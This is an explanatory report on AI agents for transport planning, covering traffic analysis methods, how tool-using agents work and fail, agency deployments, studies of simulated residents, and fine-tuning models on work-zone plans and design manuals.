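# AI agents for transport planning and analysis: what they can do, how they fail, and what public agencies need before relying on them

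## Transport analysis and AI agents: the basics

Transport analysis estimates how many people and vehicles will use a road or transit service, and how well it will carry them. Cities, regional bodies and state transport departments use it to decide what to build and how to run what they have. WSDOT's *Traffic Analysis* (2024), a chapter of Washington State's highway design manual, lists signal timing, roundabout design, sidewalk width and the land a project needs among the things that depend on it. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works through a task in several steps, calling other software and reading the results. Researchers and companies are building agents to do parts of the analyst's job, from looking up a design rule to running a traffic simulation.

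### What a planning agency analyses

Much transport analysis is local and routine. When a developer wants to build a supermarket beside a state road, the agency may ask for a traffic impact analysis. *Traffic Impact Analysis*, from a Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) manual, sets out the usual contents. The analyst examines present traffic near the site, estimates from published rates how many trips the supermarket will generate, assigns those trips to the surrounding roads, and compares future years with and without the development. If the junctions cannot handle the expected traffic, the analyst recommends improvements.

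A work-zone plan covers the period when a road is under repair. Under the US federal rule in eCFR's *Project-level procedures*, a state must prepare a plan for every significant project. The plan must cover temporary traffic control (signs, cones, closed lanes), the effect on traffic in the wider area, and what the public will hear about the project. A contractor may write the plan, but the state must approve it before the contractor uses it. Work zones cause an estimated 10 percent of congestion in urban areas and 35 percent in rural ones, according to *Work Zone Safety and Mobility and Temporary Traffic Control Devices* (2023), a proposed rule from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US government's road agency.

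A bypass forecast looks much further ahead, often twenty years or more. The agency wants to know how many drivers would leave the old road through town and whether the new one would fill up. Nobody has designed the junctions at that stage, so a detailed study of them would give false precision. FHWA accepts an approximate estimate of traffic operations as enough to find future problem spots.

Planning a bus timetable change starts with simple arithmetic. If a round trip takes 60 minutes, a bus every 15 minutes requires four vehicles and a bus every 10 minutes requires six. If congestion stretches the round trip to 66 minutes, the ten-minute service requires a seventh bus and driver. Estimating how many passengers the more frequent service would attract is harder and requires a forecasting model.

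### Three families of calculation

FHWA's *Types of Traffic Analysis Tools* sorts software into seven categories. The three that cover most of the cases above are travel demand models, microsimulation, and tools that follow a manual's procedures. The others are rough sketch methods, programs that optimise signal timings, and simulations that represent traffic more coarsely than vehicle by vehicle.

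The standard manual in the United States is the Highway Capacity Manual (HCM), now in its seventh edition, the National Academies' *Highway Capacity Manual 7th Edition* (2022). For each type of road or junction it gives a procedure: the engineer enters traffic volumes, lane layout and signal timings, and a chain of formulas yields a measure of performance. At a signalised junction that measure is control delay, which the City of SeaTac, in Washington State, defines as the increase in travel time that a vehicle experiences because of the signal. The engineer then converts the delay into a level of service, a grade from A to F. TxDOT's *Results and Measure of Effectiveness (MOEs)* gives the thresholds, in seconds of control delay per vehicle:

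| Level of service | At a signal | At a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| B | over 10, up to 20 | over 10, up to 15 |
| C | over 20, up to 35 | over 15, up to 25 |
| D | over 35, up to 55 | over 25, up to 35 |
| E | over 55, up to 80 | over 35, up to 50 |
| F | over 80 | over 50 |

Suppose the four approaches to a signalised junction carry 800, 600, 300 and 200 vehicles an hour, with average delays of 28, 31, 52 and 60 seconds. The volume-weighted average for the junction is 36.1 seconds, which is graded D. If it were just over a second lower, the grade would be C. The junction's grade also doesn't show that the approach with the least traffic gets an E. On a stop-controlled approach, a delay of 36 seconds would also be an E. A lane with more traffic than it has capacity for gets an F whatever its delay, but that rule does not apply to the grade for a whole approach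 or junction, so either can get a respectable grade even if one of its turn lanes is overloaded. HCM tools are quick, and FHWA considers them good for isolated or small facilities. They are weak where a queue at one junction interferes with the next.

Microsimulation handles that case by moving individual vehicles through a model of the streets, in time steps of one second or less. SUMO, a widely used open-source program, gives every vehicle its own route. To model two signals 150 metres apart, where the queue from one blocks the other at rush hour, the analyst first builds the network of lanes, permitted turns, speed limits and signal timings. The analyst then adds the demand, a list of vehicles with departure times and routes. During the run, each simulated driver follows the car ahead and changes lanes according to rules with adjustable settings. Whether a queue forms depends on these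 interactions. The program records travel times, delays and queue lengths, which the analyst can use to compare signal plans. FHWA rates these models as effective for heavy congestion and complicated layouts but also as slow, costly and hard to calibrate. Their results also can't be compared directly with the table above. TxDOT warns that Vissim, a commercial microsimulation program, calculates delay differently from the HCM.

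Both methods need the amount of traffic as an input, which a travel demand model can estimate. The model divides the region into zones, each with its households and jobs. It then usually follows four steps, summarised in NITC's *New Travel Demand Modeling for Our Evolving Mobility Landscape*. Trip generation estimates how many trips each zone produces. Trip distribution matches those trips to destinations and produces an origin-destination table, which lists the number of trips from each zone to every other zone. Mode choice divides the trips among car, transit, cycling and walking. Route assignment puts them on particular roads and transit lines.

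To forecast traffic on a bypass, a model might start with a suburb of 1,000 households that each make 8 trips a day, or 8,000 trips in total. A quarter of these, 2,000, go to an industrial estate on the far side of town. Nine in ten of those travellers go by car, and with 1.2 people per car that makes 1,500 vehicles. The model then divides these vehicles, along with all other traffic, between the old road and the bypass until no driver could save time by switching. Each step multiplies the result of the one before, so an error in the number of households carries through in full to the traffic on the bypass.

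*The Four Step Model*, a textbook chapter, traces the method to 1950s Chicago and calls its use near universal. The chapter also identifies a structural weakness: only route choice reaches a proper balance with congestion, while decisions about where, how, when, and whether to travel respond to it loosely or not at all. Agencies partly correct for this. The Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments (MWCOG), for example, feeds congested speeds from the last step back into distribution and mode choice, then reruns those steps. Its transit assignment, like most in the United States, does not account for crowding, which matters to anyone using such a model to judge a bus timetable.

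### Calibration and validation

A newly built model has the right streets but generic driver behavior. Calibration means adjusting the model's parameters until its output matches field measurements. TxDOT's *Calibration* states that default parameters do not count as calibrated. In Vissim, for example, vehicles by default begin looking for a lane change 656.2 feet before they need it, which may be too late. The analyst then validates the calibrated model by comparing it with observations not used in calibration, because matching the same data again would not show that the model works on anything else.

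To decide whether a match is good enough, engineers often use the GEH statistic, which compares a modelled hourly flow *m* with a counted one *c*:

GEH = √( 2(m − c)² / (m + c) )

TxDOT accepts values under 3 on state roads and up to 5 on local ones. A model with 1,100 vehicles an hour in a lane where observers counted 1,000 is off by only 10 percent, but it scores 3.09 and narrowly fails the state-road test. A model with 60 vehicles against a count of 40 passes with a score of 2.83, despite being off by 50 percent. The formula allows larger percentage errors on small flows because these errors seldom affect congestion.

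The order of work also matters. FHWA's *Guidelines for Applying Traffic Microsimulation Modeling Software* (2019) puts a separate round of error checking before calibration. If the analyst has left out a turn lane, the simulated queue will be too long, and the analyst can shorten it by making the simulated drivers more aggressive. The model then reproduces today's queue for the wrong reason and will give misleading results when someone uses it to test a different layout. Passing validation doesn't establish that a forecast is accurate either, because the observations come from present traffic.

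### How an agent works

A language model by itself produces text and nothing else. To make an agent, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program that can run other software. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, describes the arrangement, which comes down to a loop:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, along with a list of available tools and what each one does.
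2. The model reads the request, works out a plan, and writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of the tools with particular inputs.
3. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model reads the result and goes on to another call, or stops and gives its answer.

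Developers commonly cap the number of rounds, so that an agent that is getting nowhere comes to a halt.

Here is a short trace, with invented figures. A city engineer asks how much delay it would cause to close the kerb lane of eastbound Main Street, which has three lanes, from 4 to 6 p.m. The agent has tools to fetch traffic counts, to close lanes in a SUMO network, to run the simulation and to summarise the output. The model plans to simulate the street with and without the closure and subtract. It asks for the counts and gets 2,900 vehicles for the two hours. It runs the unaltered network and gets an average delay of 22 seconds per vehicle. Then it writes this call:

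`{"name": "close_lane", "arguments": {"lane": "main_east_3", "start": "16:00", "end": "18:00"}}`

The tool returns an error because the network has no such lane, and it lists the lanes on that street as main_east_0, main_east_1 and main_east_2. The model changes the 3 to a 2 and tries again, this time without an error. The second simulation gives an average delay of 61 seconds. The agent reports that the closure would add 39 seconds per vehicle, or about 31 vehicle-hours over the two hours, and stops.

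The loop is useful because the agent can recover after an error message. But each step builds on the ones before, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* warns that errors can compound. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, ten steps in a row will all be right about 60 percent of the time.

### Tools, documents and training

The model receives a tool's name, description and input specification, and later its result, but never its code. If a simulator's description doesn't specify whether speeds are in miles or kilometres per hour, the model has to guess.

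Developers used to write a separate connection between each AI application and each program it used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with a common standard, which its maintainers compare to a USB-C port. A program that supports MCP answers two basic requests, one to list its tools and one to run a tool. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

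The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification separates malformed requests, which a model can seldom repair, from failures inside the tool, such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range, which should be returned to the model so that it can try again. In both cases, a program has to detect the error first. A well-formed call with a plausible but wrong value produces a silent error, a wrong answer that looks normal. The July 2026 version of the specification creates another way for silent errors to occur. It no longer keeps a session between calls, so a simulator that holds two scenarios in memory would give the model an identifier for each, and the model would have to pass back the right one with every call. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, but leaves it to the application to offer that option.

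Agents also need knowledge of the field, and developers have two main ways to supply it. In retrieval, the system searches a document store, such as an agency's design manuals, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples from one field, which changes the model's internal parameters. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews both. Retrieval suits material that changes, because an agency that revises its manual only has to replace the document, and a reviewer can look up the passage the agent used. With a fine-tuned model, the reviewer has no such passage to check, and the agency may have to train the model again when a rule changes.

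### Chatbots, scripts and forecasts

People use the word "agent" loosely, so it helps to compare how related kinds of software would handle the same lane closure. A chatbot without tools can explain how to simulate the closure, but the engineer must carry out the steps. Any delay figure the chatbot gives comes from its training rather than from an analysis of Main Street.

A fixed script can run both simulations in an order the programmer chose in advance, but it would have stopped at the missing lane unless the programmer had foreseen that error. Anthropic defines a "workflow" as a system that places a language model inside such a predefined sequence, and an "agent" as one in which the model directs the sequence itself. It advises developers to choose the simplest arrangement that does the job. For an agency that repeats the same study every month, that will often be the script, because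 it does the same thing each time and a colleague can check it once.

A conventional machine-learning forecasting model does only one task and takes no instructions in words. Engineers might train one on years of detector readings to predict the flow on Main Street fifteen minutes from now, and it may do that very well. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025) observe in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* that such models perform poorly in cities or services unlike the ones in their training data. An agent can use one of these models as a tool, but the agent's answer is then subject to the model's limits.

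### Where an answer can go wrong

The 39-second figure for Main Street could be wrong for three reasons. One is misuse of the tool, which happened in the trace. SUMO numbers lanes from the right, starting at zero, so the kerb lane was main_east_0, but the agent closed the lane beside the median. The error message had led the agent to choose a lane that existed but wasn't the one the engineer had asked about.

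The agent could also have misread its input. The 2,900 vehicles might have been the total for both directions, or the count might have come from a school holiday, and the simulation would still have run normally.

The traffic model may also fail to match real traffic, even if the lane and the count are correct. The simulated drivers might merge later than real ones do, or the network might leave out a parallel street that half of them would take to avoid the queue. A reviewer can find a wrong lane in the log of tool calls and a wrong volume by going back to the count sheet, but to check how the simulated drivers behave, the city needs measurements from a real street with a lane closed.

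## Which planning tasks an agent can take on

Before giving a task to an agent, an agency should ask how easily someone can check the result and what would happen if it were wrong. A reviewer could find the wrong lane on Main Street in a few minutes, and at worst the city would close a lane with a bad estimate of the delay. An error in a bypass forecast can stay hidden until years after the road opens, when the money has already been spent. The table rates ten tasks on both questions. The checking times are rough judgements, and some would be different for an agency with different staff or software.

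| Task | How someone can check the result | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule in a design manual | Open the cited page (a minute) | A designer applies the wrong rule until a reviewer notices |
| Counting riders who transfer between two bus routes | Read the query and rerun it (under an hour) | Planners adjust the wrong service, and can undo it at the next timetable change |
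| Summarising public comments on a proposed rule | Reread a sample (hours), though omissions are hard to spot | The agency leaves a serious objection unanswered |
| Assigning drivers to shifts | Test every shift against the rules with a separate program (minutes) | Buses don't run, or a driver works too long without rest |
| Drafting a work-zone plan | Compare it with the standards and the site (hours) | Drivers or road workers get hurt |
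| Studying one junction with HCM procedures | Recalculate, and go back to the traffic counts (hours) | A developer pays for the wrong turn lane |
| Simulating two signals that interfere with each other | Inspect the network, settings and calibration data (days) | The new layout produces the queue it was meant to prevent |
| Forecasting traffic on a bypass | Compare the model with present traffic (weeks); the real test comes after opening | The region builds a road of the wrong size |
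| Changing live signal timings | Watch the detectors (minutes), after the change has taken effect | Queues form at once, and crashes may follow |
| Choosing transit fares and taxes | No correct answer exists to compare with | Residents pay for a policy they may not want |

Whether a planning task suits an agent depends on whether someone can check the result before it takes effect. Document search and ridership queries are the obvious places to start. Assigning drivers to shifts has graver consequences, but it may suit an agent almost as well, because the rules on hours, rest and licences are explicit and ordinary software can test a whole roster before anyone works it. A signal timing plan is also quick to check once it is running, but by then motorists have already sat in the queue, so it needs to be simulated first.

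The bypass forecast is hard to check even when experts make it. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) cites a 2003 finding by Flyvbjerg and colleagues that about 85 percent of rail projects and half of road projects had demand forecasts that were off by more than 20 percent. It also cites a 2013 estimate by Hartgen that twenty-year forecasts for major roads have a margin of error of at least 30 percent either way. If an agent's mistake shifted the forecast by 15 percent, the traffic count on the finished road would probably not reveal it.

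Whether an agent saves any work also depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to count transfers by hand. If an agent takes five minutes and the analyst spends another twenty checking the query, the agency saves over three and a half hours. If a simulation takes an analyst three days and a reviewer needs two days to check the agent's network and settings, the agency saves at most one day, and a single failed review would use that up.

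Some agencies already have a procedure for screening such proposals. The Texas transport department's AI strategy, updated in January 2026, notes the rise of agentic AI over the previous year and includes a readiness form and a decision matrix for ranking possible uses (TxDOT, 2026).

### Four levels of action

The agency also has to decide how far an agent may go with a task. There are four levels:

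1. The agent answers a question from documents or records. It might report last year's traffic count on Main Street.
2. It drafts something for a person to edit and issue, such as the public notice of the lane closure.
3. It runs an analysis. It chooses the counts and settings, runs the simulation and reports a delay that appears in no existing record.
4. It changes a live system, for example by lengthening the green light on the detour.

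At the first three levels, an agent's error can affect the street only if a person acts on it. A level restricts the agent only if the software's permissions enforce it, because an agent told not to change the traffic signals still has access to them.

An agent asked to look up a number can easily end up doing analysis. Suppose a planner asks how many people transferred from route 7 to route 8. The agent can look up the number if the fare system records transfers, but if the system records only card taps, the agent has to decide how long a gap between two taps still counts as a transfer. A 30-minute limit and a 90-minute limit would give different totals, and the planner might never learn that the agent had chosen one.

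Products often span several levels. *Optibus Launches AI Agent Designed Specifically for Public Transit Operations* (Haynes, 2026) describes an agent that Optibus has built into its transit scheduling software. It can tell a dispatcher where a bus is, which is an answer. It can find a qualified driver for an open shift by comparing availability, certifications, overtime limits and contract terms. It can also generate a whole schedule that accounts for labour agreements and drivers' preferences, which is a draft if a planner edits it and an analysis if the planner relies on its estimates of cost or demand. During a disruption, it suggests responses to the dispatcher. If selecting a suggestion sent new instructions to drivers, the agent would be one click away from changing a live system.

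An agency that buys such a product therefore needs to approve each function separately. Optibus says its agent keeps people in charge and draws on more than a decade of work with operators and agencies in over 7,000 cities, but an agency would still need to know how often a generated roster breaks a rest rule.

### What agencies and companies are using or planning

The Greater Dayton Regional Transit Authority in Ohio is testing a tool, developed by a fare-collection technology company, that answers staff questions about ridership, tickets and fare validation. According to *How Dayton is using AI to accelerate transit analysis* (2026), an article in Cities Today, the tool completed in five minutes an analysis that used to require significant manual work. Planetizen's *This Ohio town is using AI to speed up transit analysis* (2026) adds that the tool correctly identified which routes riders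 transferred from to reach key commuter routes.

That puts the tool at the first level, though the way it defines a transfer may involve some analysis. One correct result is encouraging but is not enough to estimate an error rate. The authority is sensibly still focusing its tests on accuracy and has not yet tried to measure productivity. It is also using the tool to study ridership by route for a network redesign, where a wrong count would do more harm than in a monthly report. The tool appeals partly because employees can get an answer without a specialist analyst. But the analyst may be the only person who knows about faults in the data, such as card readers that were broken on one route for half of March.

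Via, a company that designs and runs transit services, has published a more detailed account of an agent for its own staff. *Beyond Dashboards*, by Taub and Drucker, describes how the agent combines separate tools for service descriptions, performance figures, maps and outside data. When asked which on-demand services in Texas made the biggest performance gains in the latest quarter, it finds the services, chooses the measures and ranks the changes. This is closer to analysis than to looking up an answer, because the ranking depends on the measures the agent chooses. A service that gained riders while its buses ran later could rank near the top or near the bottom.

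In another of Via's examples, the agent was asked what the best-used services had in common. It identified the top four and examined their attributes. Via concluded that university shuttles do better because they serve concentrated demand in small areas with predictable travel. This is plausible, but the steps Via lists do not include examining the worst-used services, and the explanation would fail if university shuttles were common among those too.

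Via tests the agent on questions whose answers its staff have confirmed by hand. A second language model scores each new answer on whether its facts and conclusions match the confirmed answer and whether its numbers fall within a tolerance, for example 5 percent. A score of 0.8 or more passes and a score below 0.6 fails. Comparing answers with known ones is the right kind of test, but a 5 percent tolerance can miss a reversed ranking. If two services carried 50,000 and 51,500 riders, an answer of 49,000 for the second would be within the tolerance but would rank it below the first, and only the second model's check of the conclusions could catch the error. Taub and Drucker describe the scoring in detail but do not report how many questions the agent passes.

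The MIT Transit Lab is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it won $2.1 million from Google's philanthropic arm for a three-year project, the Public Transit Intelligence Hub. Control-room staff now follow dozens of radio feeds and screens that do not share information. The hub would put monitoring, operations and passenger messages on one open-source platform. It will combine predictive models, optimisation programs and a language model, according to a Mass Transit report quoted in Planetizen's *MIT to create AI-powered hub for public transportation companies* (2026).

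Planetizen also calls the hub a platform "that an AI manages", which would suggest the fourth level. The project's director, Awad Abdelhalim, describes a more limited goal in Brehm (2026), *MIT Transit Lab to develop an AI platform for public transit agencies*, which is to give staff better information and leave the decisions to them. That would make the hub a tool for answers and analyses, though its users have little time to check them. The work is just beginning, so there are no accuracy results yet.

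In December 2025 the software company Salesforce announced that the US Department of Transportation would deploy its AI agents. Salesforce suggested that the agents could manage complaints or check grant applications for compliance. Its only suggestion involving traffic analysis was that they could analyse weather and traffic data to send real-time alerts. Nextgov/FCW's *Transportation planning to expand its use of agentic AI capabilities* (2025) called it unclear how and when the deployment would happen, and a Salesforce executive said that the department was still in the "planning stages". The announcement (Salesforce, 2025) warns that it may refer to features still in development.

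By July 2026 the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, was describing wider use of AI in the department, mostly for paperwork. He said AI could help staff digest the tens of thousands of comments they receive on complicated rules, and would be instrumental in reviewing hundreds of grant applications. Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026) also reports him saying that AI had helped cut the time to produce new software from 18 months to 18 weeks. PYMNTS's *Government by AI* (2026), drawing on a ProPublica investigation, describes a plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini in minutes or seconds. These uses belong to the first two levels. The figures officials have given measure speed, so they are little help in judging whether a summary of 30,000 comments left out an important one.

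### Simulated residents and political choice

The last row of the table is the hardest case for the two scales. Yan and colleagues asked whether language models could stand in for residents in choosing a transport policy. They simulated a referendum in Chicago in which a language model represented each of the city's 77 community areas. The ballot offered all 27 combinations of three transit fares ($0.75, $1.25 or $1.75 a trip), three sales tax rates to fund transit (0.5, 1 or 1.5 percent) and three driving fees ($0, $0.50 or $1 a trip).

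A conventional transport model first estimated travel times and costs under each policy. Each agent received these estimates, considered its community's income, other spending and access to destinations, and ranked five policies. The researchers counted the votes by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the policy with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice until one policy has a majority.

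With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the voters, a policy combining a 1 percent tax, a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 driving fee won all ten rounds. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5, that policy won four rounds, and the same fare and fee with a 0.5 percent tax won the other six. When the researchers gave the agents local data, such as income and reliance on transit, no policy won with both models.

The study estimates that a bus trip would take 57.4 minutes under the 0.5 percent tax and 55.8 minutes under the 1 percent tax. A household that spends $20,000 a year on taxed goods would pay $100 more a year under the higher tax. Chicagoans might disagree about whether saving 1.6 minutes a trip is worth that much, but the simulation's result depended on which company's model was used to simulate the votes.

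Yan and colleagues have a reasonable case for simulating public votes with AI agents. Planning models find the best policy for a goal set in advance, but the public may then reject it, which delays or stops the project. Surveys, hearings and focus groups are slow, costly and separate from the modelling. A simulated vote could warn planners early that a proposal is likely to fail. The results also looked plausible in several ways. For example, the same policy won under three voting rules when the agents used GPT-4o, and agents representing low-income areas tended to prefer lower taxes. However, the researchers did not compare the votes with the views of real Chicago residents, which they leave to future work, and they acknowledge that the match with reality remains uncertain.

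Other researchers have made that kind of comparison, with mostly poor results. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean profiles to six recent models and compared their answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. The models' answers differed from the public's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, no model got the direction right more than half the time. The simulated people were also too alike. In the main model tested, two profiles of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options on the original questionnaire 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real respondents.

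A correct average can hide the same problem. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight fairly small open models with 843 Americans who had rated affordable housing at two distances from their homes. Moving the project from two miles away to an eighth of a mile away reduced owners' support by 0.285 points more than renters', on a four-point scale. The best model produced a similar difference of 0.242 points. But its answers within each group typically varied only about a tenth as much as people's did, and reversing the order of the questions shifted its result by 0.367 points, more than the difference between owners and renters.

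*From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026) turned 514 German survey respondents into agents and simulated their support for ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars. Each agent began with the real person's answer. Over 16 simulated quarters, support drifted towards the top of the scale even when the researchers introduced no outside events. It also drifted differently with German and English prompts, although the prompt language should not affect respondents' opinions.

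*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) provides the best evidence for simulated respondents. Imam fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. On opinion surveys from the families used in training, the model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a demographic statistical model. The task may explain part of the contrast with the Korean study, because Imam's model predicts how a group departs from a known reference distribution, whereas the Korean profiles had to choose sides as individuals. Imam also connected the model to a simulation of a planned metro closure. The model predicts that responses will vary with age, and Imam fixed this prediction in advance so that it can be scored later. Until the closure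 provides data, the 84 percent figure applies only to survey answers, not to how people travel.

The political objection would remain even if models predicted better, because simulated residents cannot give the city a mandate. If a future model could forecast a Chicago referendum to within a percentage point, the agency could test that forecast with a poll, making it a checkable analysis like others in the table. But no poll can show which policy the city ought to adopt. Residents who vote can also change their minds after hearing an argument, and can remove officials who ignored them.

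Someone has to choose a goal for the conventional model too, so removing the simulated voters would not remove politics from the analysis. In Chicago, the policy with the greatest total benefit to travellers combined a 1.5 percent tax, a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 driving fee. The policy that did most for the worst-off traveller had the same tax and fare but a $1 driving fee. An agent can calculate both policies and show who gains and who pays under each, but elected officials or voters have to choose between the goals.

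Language models may be more useful before people vote. Jang and colleagues suggest using them to bring out arguments and perspectives, which does not require the simulated speakers to match the population. *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) went further by having 200 people each talk with two chatbots about a street redesign adapted from a project in Lausanne, with new bike lanes, more greenery and fewer parking spaces. One chatbot used the city's planning documents to answer factual questions, and the other raised trade-offs and other people's points of view. The participants then voted on the redesign themselves.

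## Ways of making an agent a transport specialist

A general language model can explain what a work zone is, but it may not know how Wisconsin lays out a work-zone plan or which revision of a manual is in force. Vendors and researchers call an agent "domain-specific" once they have added this kind of knowledge, which they can do in four ways: putting worked examples in the prompt, letting the model search a store of manuals, fine-tuning it on material from the field, or giving it a library of written procedures and scripts. An agency should ask which of these a product uses, because the technique determines how much work is needed when a manual changes. The times in the table are rough estimates for one revised chapter.

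| Technique | What changes in the system | Work when a manual changes | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The text sent with each request | Swap the examples (minutes) | Any rule the examples don't happen to show |
| Retrieval | A searchable document store beside the model | Replace the document, rebuild the index and remove the old edition (hours) | Know-how that nobody wrote down, or a passage the search misses |
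| Fine-tuning | The model's internal parameters | Collect new examples, retrain and retest (weeks) | A source page for a reviewer to open |
| Library of procedures | A folder of instructions and scripts that the agent can open | Edit every affected procedure and rerun its checks (hours to days) | Local traffic counts, or evidence that a simulation matches the street |

### Learning from past work-zone plans

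The fullest test of the first and third techniques comes from Wisconsin, where engineers write work-zone plans on a ten-section form and review can take days or weeks. The first three sections describe the project, the work and present traffic. Sections four to nine cover strategies for managing traffic, expected impacts, traffic analysis, public information, incident response and staging of the work. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could draft those six sections from the first three.

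The researchers turned 843 finished plans from 2019 to 2025 into 5,048 training examples, each pairing the project facts with one section the engineers had written. They set aside a tenth of the plans for testing and kept each plan's examples together, so that no model was tested on a project it had trained on. The six models were open and had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Because the plans contain locations, schedules and detour routes, the researchers ran the models on their own institution's computers and left out GPT, Claude and Gemini.

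The main score averages four measures of how many words and phrases a draft shares with the engineers' text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.5 with no examples, 45.0 with three past plans in the prompt, and 56.4 after fine-tuning. The version with twice as many parameters did no better, at 56.3.

Much of the first jump probably comes from learning the form. The prompt that scored 13.5 named the section to fill in and gave the project facts, but included neither the form's layout nor Wisconsin's standard list of strategies. Showing the model three plans picked at random from the archive supplied both and raised the score by 31.5 points without any training, compared with 42.9 points from fine-tuning.

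A plan can score high on word overlap and still be wrong. Suppose an engineer wrote "Close the right lane from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m." A draft that closes the left lane shares nine of those ten words. "Shut the kerbside lane overnight" means nearly the same thing but shares only two. The engineer's plan may also have been a poor choice, or one of several good ones.

Sheng and colleagues therefore also compared the strategies themselves. Recall is the share of the engineers' strategies that the model also listed, and precision is the share of the model's strategies that the engineers had chosen. These are the ranges across the six fine-tuned models:

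| Part of the plan | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Work-zone strategies | 35–40% | 26–33% |
| Public information | 52–63% | 45–55% |
| Incident management | 48–65% | 48–56% |

In the part that matters most for safety, the models missed more than half of what the engineers chose, and at least two thirds of the models' proposals were ones the engineers had not chosen. The incident-management figures are weaker than they look, because two standard entries, an emergency response plan and coordination with emergency responders, make up 95.3 percent of all such strategies in the archive. A form with both entries already ticked would have captured nearly all the engineers' incident-management choices, along with some surplus entries, while no model captured more than 65 percent.

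Some of the mismatches are harmless. On a project with 16 work-zone strategies, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B found 14 and added five others. It missed "reduced lane widths" but proposed a reduced shoulder width, which an engineer might accept. Sheng and colleagues warn that these figures measure agreement with past plans, not whether the engineering is sound.

The model's output in another of their cases is harder to excuse. The engineers had chosen a shoulder closure, flagging (workers directing alternating traffic through one lane) and two kinds of sign, for $2,500 in total. The model kept the flagging and one kind of sign, then added four strategies, including a full road closure. It estimated the total cost at $52,000, with $50,000 for the closure and nothing for the flagging. These estimates were bound to be unreliable, because the first three sections don't contain the information needed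 to make them. In a field the engineers had left blank, the model also wrote that the work would proceed in three stages and referred the reader to an attached sheet. Nothing in the project facts supported this. The invented justification worries me mainly because it reads exactly like a real one.

The archive also has few plans for large, long projects, where a bad plan can do the most damage. Of the 798 plans with a type label, only 4 covered such projects, while 645 covered moderately complex work and 149 covered small jobs. A tenth of the plans were set aside for testing, so the test may not have included any of the four. The models also write each section separately, so a staging plan can contradict the strategy list. No practising engineers rated the drafts, and the study did not measure whether drafting this way saves time. The smaller models produce all six sections in about a minute,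 but an engineer then has to work out which strategies don't belong.

Past plans also become poor training data when a rule changes. If Wisconsin adopted a new requirement, all 843 plans would still follow the old one, and the department would have to write new examples by hand or wait for engineers to produce some. Another state would need to fine-tune on its own plans.

### Training on a manual or looking it up

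An alternative is to train on the rules themselves. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Customized Generative AI Agent for Transportation Engineering Practice*, did this with three federal documents: the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which is the 1,161-page national standard for signs, signals and road markings, and two policy papers on automated vehicles from 2018 and 2020.

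Like the Wisconsin team, they used low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. A language model holds most of its parameters in large grids of numbers. The method freezes each original grid *W* and trains two thin grids, *A* and *B*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The adapted model then uses

W′ = W + AB

With Chen and colleagues' setting, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid requires training 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One graphics card was enough, so computing is a small part of an agency's retraining cost. Most of the cost is staff time for preparing the material and testing the result.

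The gains from fine-tuning varied widely across the six models, which had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. On BLEU-4, a measure of overlap in runs of up to four words, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.9 to 58.1 and Llama-3.1-8B from 7.9 to 57.9, but Phi-3.5 Mini rose only from 7.1 to 8.0 and Baichuan-7B from 7.4 to 9.4. An agency therefore can't assume that a fine-tuning method that worked on one model will work on another. The study scored only text overlap, so a model could score well by reproducing the manual's phrasing while getting a threshold wrong. It also did not compare fine-tuning with letting the model look up the passage.

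One of its sample answers shows the problem with dates. Asked which automated-vehicle programmes the US Postal Service is running "now", the model listed three in the present tense, although its training documents were years old. Two of the names still had the numbers 52 and 53 attached, apparently footnote markers. Chen and colleagues trained on the December 2023 edition of the MUTCD, which the federal government has since revised. A user could not tell from an answer which edition it reflected.

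Asking a model for its sources is a weak safeguard. In *Examining the effectiveness of generative AI applications to address transportation engineering issues*, Basnet and Chang (2026) put ten transport safety questions, each worded for three kinds of user, to ten widely used AI platforms. The 300 responses contained 2,102 references, and the researchers could verify 962 (46 percent) as credible. They checked each reference's authors, date, relevance and link, so a reference could fail because of a dead link as well as an invented author. Either way, a reviewer would have had to check every reference before relying on it.

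Retrieval makes that check easier because the system can show the passage it used. The system first splits each document into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It then converts the user's question the same way, finds the chunks with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt.

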